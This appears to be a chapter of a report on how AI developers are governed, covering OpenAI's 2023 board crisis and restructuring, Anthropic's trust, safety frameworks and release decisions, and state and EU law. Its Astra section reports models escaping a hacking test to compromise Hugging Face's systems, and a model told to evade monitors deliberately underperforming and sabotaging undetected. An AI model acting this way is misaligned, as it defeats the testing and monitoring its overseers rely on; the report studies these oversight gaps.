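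Over the weekend investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. One investor, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and many employees stood to lose a lot of money. On Sunday night the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

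Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back immediately, and he agreed to an inquiry.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of their findings, in March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also faulted the directors for acting in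 haste, without warning important stakeholders or hearing Altman's side. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

Outsiders can't check these conclusions, just as they couldn't check Covington & Burling's unpublished findings about Uber. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal clears him of less than it may seem to, because very little conduct forces a board to dismiss anyone, and directors can replace a chief executive they no longer trust.

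### Why the legal power was not enough

Nobody seriously disputed that the four directors had the right to dismiss Altman. To make the dismissal last, they also needed a successor whom the staff would follow, investors who would keep paying for computing power, and reasons they could state in public. They had arranged none of these. Many employees trusted Altman, and the directors gave them almost no evidence that they shouldn't.

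The directors could have held out and let the staff leave. According to the *New York Times*, when OpenAI executives told Toner that the company might collapse, she replied that this could be consistent with the board's mission. Her answer shocked people, but a nonprofit whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity might reasonably prefer no company to a dangerous one. But OpenAI's collapse wouldn't have stopped the work. Microsoft had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and had offered to employ its staff, so the same people could have continued it at a company with no comparable mission.

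Kalanick's opponents at Uber, by contrast, lacked the board votes to dismiss him but had money, allies and a public scandal on their side. A board that wants to use its legal power to dismiss a chief executive probably needs some of the same support. It can prepare by documenting its reasons, having a successor ready and talking to major investors first, although each conversation makes it more likely that the chief executive will find out and organize against the board.

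The power to delay a product launch is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive. If a committee asks for two more weeks of tests, the staff keep their jobs and their shares barely change in value, so people have less reason to fight the decision.

### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into an ordinary public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working in fields such as health care and education, with no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder.

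Two state attorneys general, whose offices supervise charities, resisted OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She began a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The department has an interest in taking the credit, but OpenAI did abandon its original plan during the review. This is the clearest case so far of outsiders making OpenAI's leaders change their plans.

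OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the foundation owned 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees 47%. The foundation's power comes mainly from a special class of shares called Class N.

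| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The foundation's board alone |
| Removing one of the company's directors | The foundation's board, or two-thirds of the company's shareholders |
| Dismissing the company's chief executive | The company's board |
| Halting the release of a model | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Changing the company's mission, selling the company, or creating new shares that can elect directors | The company, with the foundation's written approval |

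Other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. They would also have struggled to get enough votes in 2025. If every share carried one vote, shareholders other than the foundation had 74% of the votes and needed about 67%, so roughly nine-tenths of their shares would have had to vote for removal. They could not have reached that total without Microsoft. Even if they had succeeded, the foundation would have chosen the replacements.

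The conditions also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The board of an ordinary public benefit corporation decides for itself how to weigh society's interests against shareholders', as The Fletcher School points out. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the company's safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, would allow it.

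OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides what counts as a safety and security matter. A decision to shorten testing to meet a launch date plainly counts. A decision to launch twice as many products a year looks commercial, but it leaves less time to test each one. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) identifies lobbying as another area where the company may put its commercial interests first. Not For Private Gain is a coalition of advocates that campaigned against the restructuring, and one signer is a former OpenAI employee. The statement still called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan, but a step back from the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the whole business and profit always came second.

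The agreement gives California some means of enforcement. The foundation must tell Bonta's office at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its Class N rights. Its directors must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. But the foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares, so the arrangement depends heavily on who sits on that board.

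### The foundation's directors and the Musk trial

In the summer of 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. A director on both boards has to supervise decisions he or she helped make. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the two boards would disagree less often than boards with different members.

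Not For Private Gain (2026) counts six of those ten directors as having business ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. The agreements require the company's board to have a majority of independent directors, but let that board decide who is independent. A director who needs the latest model for his own business has some reason to dislike delays in releasing it, although buying a company's software doesn't necessarily compromise anyone's judgment.

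The foundation's wealth also depends on the company's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, and it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. OpenAI presents this as a link between commercial success and charitable work. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this link gives the foundation a reason to favor speed, including in the safety committee's decisions.

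Much of what the public knows about the committee's work comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit business dismantled, and Altman and Brockman removed (Ruwitch, 2026). If he had won all this, a judge would have overruled OpenAI's leaders more thoroughly than any board has.

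The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. On May 18, a nine-person advisory jury decided after about two hours that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that the restructuring was proper. Musk also had a commercial interest in the case because he owns a competitor.

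Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had delayed a release on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would cost the company much money.

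Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A foundation can reasonably leave research to the company, but to judge the company's safety work, it needs people who can examine that work independently. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The committee probably depends on the company's staff for most of what it knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, but it has not said whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs.

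In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. He once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he also advises the federal government on testing AI models. He will recuse himself from the government work where it involves OpenAI or the evaluation of any model. He attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. His appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to satisfy the attorneys general's demand for a second director who serves only the foundation.

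Christiano is willing to criticize the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge developers by behavior that outsiders can verify. He brings the kind of expertise that Theranos's board lacked, but he has one vote on the foundation's board.

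OpenAI also filed confidentially for a public stock listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). The foundation would have to approve any new kind of share that could elect directors, so public shareholders would not automatically gain a say in who runs the company. But they would expect growth, and a falling share price could put pressure on directors even without a shareholder vote.

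### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation before OpenAI became one. Its founders decided this was not enough, because the legal form lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an independent body of five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

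The trust owns a special class of stock whose only important right is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could choose one of five. Its share of the seats was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei or stop a release themselves, but they can choose directors who might, and the company must tell them before taking certain major steps.

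The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with the company. The chair is Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. More recent appointees include Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security research institute, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Christiano was an original trustee until he left for a government job in 2024, so he has now served on the mission-based bodies of both companies.

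The trust has used its power to appoint directors. It chose Jay Kreps, who runs a data software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic later announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He has taken dozens of medicines through a demanding approval process, which is relevant because directors may have to decide whether a product is ready. The board also includes Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust's appointments show that it functions, but none is known to have gone against the founders' wishes, so it is unclear whether the trust would choose a director whom Amodei opposed.

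Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large majority of their votes support the change, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic describes this as a safeguard in case an experimental design goes wrong. The safeguard is sensible if the trustees become incompetent or stop doing their job, but shareholders could also use it to weaken the trust just when it was about to do something they disliked.

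The danger depends on who has those votes. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but court documents reported by the *New York Times* in 2025 showed that Google had no voting rights or board seat. Large investors can still have influence without votes. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer to hire the staff gave it more influence than a vote would have. Anthropic also depends on Google and Amazon for much of its computing power, which gives both companies influence beyond their rights as shareholders.

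Anthropic's planned listing will change who owns the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's October 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public. Zuckerberg and Musk each have shares with extra votes. The headline also names the *New York Times* as a model. A family trust elects most of the directors of the newspaper's parent company, and public shareholders elect the rest.

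Extra votes for founders protect the founders, while independent trustees with the right to elect directors can restrain both founders and public shareholders. If a company combines the two models, its founders' votes may also count toward the majority that can rewrite the trustees' powers. The trustees would then restrain the founders only for as long as the founders accepted it.

### A real check, or one that gives way?

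The mission-based structures fill some of the gaps that made the earlier failures possible. Unlike Holmes, Altman has only one vote on the foundation's board, and Amodei can't appoint Anthropic's trustees. An OpenAI employee who believes a model is unsafe can identify a committee with the authority to stop it, whereas Erika Cheung had to write to a federal regulator. If OpenAI's directors ignore the mission when deciding about safety, two attorneys general can sue them on behalf of the public without owning shares or having lost money.

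These bodies may also stop plans that benefit investors at outsiders' expense. Directors who must consider only the mission have to weigh the harm to outsiders, so they can reject such a plan even if every shareholder wants it.

Critics reply that legal authority has mattered little once money was at stake. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argues in Fortune (2026) that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold either board accountable for it. The separate rule requiring directors to put the mission first on safety issues partly addresses his objection, but the mission doesn't define what "safe" means.

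Weissman spoke before Kolter testified about the two delays, and the nonprofit did try to impose its judgment when it dismissed Altman. But the failure of that attempt supports the broader criticism. Investors and employees reversed the decision in five days, most of the directors who had voted for it lost their seats, and any future director will remember this. OpenAI also depends on far more outside money than it did then. In early 2026, investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

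The 2023 crisis shows money defeating principle, but the mission-based directors may also have made mistakes. If the WilmerHale summary is right, they acted hastily and for reasons other than product safety, and their employees had good reason to demand an explanation. A structure that let four people close a company without explanation would have serious dangers of its own, and some resistance from staff is healthy.

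Kolter's testimony supports the new structure more strongly than the dismissal counts against it, because the committee's job is to judge releases, not to choose the chief executive. But a short delay does a developer little harm. The committee would face a harder test if it wanted to hold back a model for six months when the model had cost billions of dollars to train and rivals were about to match it. Altman, investors and the many employees who own shares would then have strong reasons to resist. No mission-based body at an AI developer is publicly known to have won a dispute of that size.

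## Risk oversight and release decisions at AI developers

OpenAI's safety committee, like the directors of the other frontier AI developers, can object only to dangers that somebody has looked for, found and reported. Their oversight therefore depends heavily on who tests the models and whom the testers answer to.

Risk oversight was weak at all three startups. Theranos's laboratory directors answered to Holmes, FTX had no risk department, and Uber's self-driving unit made the manager who had to keep the cars running responsible for risk as well. AI developers have put far more of their risk oversight in writing. The five leading developers have all published safety frameworks, and with each major model they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

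### Who assesses a model and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every model that might cross a danger threshold and collect the results in a report. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes known routes to severe harm much easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

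The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

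The advisory group acts as a risk function but has little independence. The chief executive or his delegate appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. But decisions should be easier to trace than at FTX, where nobody could establish who had approved a payment. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning and give employees a summary on request, so a chief executive who overruled the group would find it hard to hide.

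Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on a release. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. In April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that chooses some of its directors, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The trust's approval makes it harder for management to pick agreeable reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has separate rules on choosing reviewers and on their access.

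The other three developers publish less about who makes release decisions. The table draws on the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

| Developer | Who assesses a model | Who can object | Who decides | Who checks the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own testers and the Safety Advisory Group | The advisory group, and the board's safety committee | The chief executive or a delegate | Outside testers, when OpenAI chooses to use them |
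| Anthropic | Its own staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and that officer (2025 policy) | Outside reviewers of some Risk Reports, with the trust's approval |
| Google DeepMind | Its own staff | Internal safety councils | A company governance body | Outside testers for some models |
| Meta | Its own staff | Internal reviewers | Senior research or product leaders | Outside experts for some tests |
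| xAI | Its own staff | "Risk owners" inside the company | No named person or committee | Outside reviewers, at xAI's discretion |

How strict a framework is depends on its thresholds. xAI's 2025 version allowed a release if the model was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a public test of lying. OpenAI's rules are more demanding, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes them for not specifying how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" the risk lets the people making the decision choose how sure to be.

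### Internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applied the three lines model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2022). Researchers and product teams are the first line, safety and compliance staff are the second, and internal audit is the third. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), he argued that an audit team independent of senior management could find safety practices that don't work, tell the board about risks without going through the chief executive, and give worried employees someone to approach. He also warned that managers could capture the team, that it would slow the company down, and that its value depends on whether its members can spot the problems.

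European regulation now includes a structure very close to the three lines model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commits companies that sign it to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the process works. An internal audit function "or equivalent" has to support the assurance role.

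Companies have been slower to show that they have such a team. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European code and California law, describes legal and compliance reviews of the company's risk management but mentions no internal audit. OpenAI may regard these reviews as equivalent to an internal audit, although lawyers and compliance staff normally advise management. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies do, but their 2025 AI frameworks give these auditors no role in checking model assessments.

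OpenAI uses outside auditors to examine its information security, including who can access the files that contain a model. Testing companies also attack its models before release. Neither check establishes whether OpenAI's staff followed its safety procedures.

The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 illustrates the difference. The company's models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later, according to Fortune (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training and test run in which models used tools, having concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. An internal auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of all runs with a list of monitored ones, but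 might not have seen its importance, since OpenAI's own specialists had misjudged it.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to launch

Astra was already in development when the break-in happened and played no part in it. In response, OpenAI stopped runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release next.

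On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

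The evidence grew stronger over the next four weeks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, though it may have seen some of them in training. Staff therefore tested it on more recent flaws, and during those tests the model found and used two previously unknown ones. In another test, specialists asked it to break into a widely used browser without giving it any hints. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and needed 12 more to adapt its attack to the official release.

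Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement but less clear-cut evidence of danger. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI still gave Astra the higher rating, which is some evidence that the company was not looking for an excuse to avoid its own rules.

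Following those rules was less straightforward.

| What the framework provided for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It was still rewriting the framework on August 18 |
| Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for Critical models | It paused Astra work that did not meet its new controls and let other Astra work continue |
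| Protect the model during development as well as after release | It isolated test environments, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all of Astra's tool use |
| The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership decides | The group made a recommendation, and leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |
| The board's safety committee oversees the decision | OpenAI's launch announcements do not describe what the committee did |

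Read strictly, OpenAI's framework required it to stop all work on Astra until it had a complete standard for Critical models. On a looser reading, the controls it announced on August 7 were that standard, and work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a framework requirement. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance without needing agreement from anyone outside the company.

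Because of the restrictions, many Astra runs were still on hold on August 18, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted ten days later. Monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models needed. That same day, OpenAI told reporters it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

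OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model on September 3, four weeks after the first warning. It restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

Tests of the safeguards gave grounds for confidence. With other layers of protection switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies tried to get past the complete system and reported no serious breach. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in more than half of the tests.

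But Astra is also harder to monitor. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. These tests don't show whether Astra tends to do this without being told to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

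Compared with Uber's self-driving unit, OpenAI had more tests, more people examining them, and a written rule that slowed the work before anyone outside the company reported a problem with Astra. OpenAI's executives still made the final decision, and their company would gain from the launch.

It is also unclear who will make the next such judgment. OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025) and hired one from Anthropic in February 2026. He had moved to other work by August. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it, and a spokesperson told TNW that the leaders for each type of risk report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic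 model risks*, 2026).

Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner than a central team, whose warnings are easy to ignore. But dividing the work may leave no single team able to see how several risks combine. If OpenAI's account is right, the specialists at least don't report to the people selling the product.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Outsiders have difficulty proving that growth pressure led a company to shorten its tests, because the company can say it has become better at testing. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

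A year later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to assess new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is plausible for tests made up of thousands of standard questions, but less convincing for dangers that people discover by trying unusual things. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

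Late reports are easier to verify, because anyone can compare the dates.

| Model | Release | Safety report | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

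Customers were using the models before anyone outside the company could examine the evidence. A late report does not prove that the tests were late, since the company may have finished them and been slow to write them up. Google's reply is weak because calling a release experimental does not change what the public can do with the model.

OpenAI also failed to keep a promise about computing power. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of what it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing former and current staff, that the team never received anything near that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was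 committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

OpenAI's promise to set aside a fifth of its computing power became more expensive to keep as demand for ChatGPT grew, because the company could otherwise use that power to train or run products. No board committee or auditor is publicly known to have checked whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its restrictions achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

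Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and every developer scored 8. If one dropped to 4, the clause would let the others drop to 5 but no further. It therefore limits a race to the bottom among companies that honor it, but how far they may lower their safeguards depends on the least careful developer.

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) contrasted the clause with OpenAI's earlier policy of releasing nothing above "medium" risk. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the High and Critical levels describe a model's abilities before safeguards are applied.

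In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026, it replaced this commitment with a more flexible system of goals and Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models while its competitors carried on.

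Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause would hand the lead to a less careful company. But any developer can make this argument at any time, and it is most tempting when a pause would be most expensive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of them presumably chose where to work or invest because of those promises. A written commitment restrains a company only if changing it would hurt the company more than keeping it, and Anthropic could change this one itself.

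### Harm after release: Grok and Character.AI

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, the social network owned by the same company. xAI apologized and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok imitate extremist posts for about 16 hours. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the worst posts.

A more serious failure followed around the new year, when users had Grok edit photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualize them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. X said it removed illegal material. The company first limited image generation to paying users, then blocked such edits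 of real people.

The estimate depends on how the group classified its sample, but even if it were ten times too high, there would still be thousands of images of children. This abuse was foreseeable because other image tools had already caused the same problem. The public record doesn't establish whether xAI ignored a warning or never considered the risk, so it is better evidence that safeguards were weak than that growth pressure was the cause.

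Character.AI, a startup whose users talk to invented characters, is a clearer case of a company growing faster than its safeguards. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and within two years it had millions of users and a valuation of $1 billion. It admitted users as young as 13. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of its characters. His mother sued that October, and other families later sued too.

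The company said it was heartbroken and announced new protections for minors on the day of the first suit. It introduced a separate model for teenagers two months later and stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. It took these measures only after it had millions of users, though none of them required a scientific breakthrough. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families, so no jury decided whether the product had caused the deaths.

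Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* in *Futurism*. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason. Google had hired away the founders in 2024 under a deal worth about $2.7 billion, which paid investors well. In December 2026, Character.AI said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform.

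### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, had eight outside experts grade eight developers for its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. The 35 indicators included the companies' tests for dangerous abilities and the quality of their frameworks. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies' published risk management against practice in other industries. Its scores below are from July 2025.

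| Developer | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Meta | D | 22% |

Both ratings place Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of other developers, but neither rates any developer as good. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the raters read many of the same documents. A company that writes a detailed policy but ignores it can outscore a careful company that discloses little. Both ratings also predate the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's 2026 policy change, and neither would have revealed that OpenAI was monitoring only some of its runs.

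### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use those assessments in release decisions, whether they use outside assessors, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow it. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

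SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage risk, but it does not require a risk function, internal audit or an outside assessment. Disclosure helps outsiders catch broken promises, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in early 2026.

An early dispute exposed another weakness in the law, which requires developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves and can revise at any time. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Fortune, 2026). The framework calls for protections against misbehavior by a High-rated model when it is used widely within the company. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only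 if the model could also work for long periods without human direction, which it judged this one could not. It said it was confident that it had complied. The framework is ambiguous on this point, because it mentions the combination of the two abilities in its description of the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely. Developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

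The European code goes furthest on internal governance. Companies must assign the four roles, give the people in them enough authority and resources, and generally have outside experts evaluate their most capable models. They can skip the evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

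In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

Evaluators working inside a company could see what it leaves out of a system card. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and one of the models involved was never released, so tests just before a launch would have come too late. The evaluators' value would depend on who pays them, whether they can report to the government without the company's permission, and how long they stay before they start to think like its employees.

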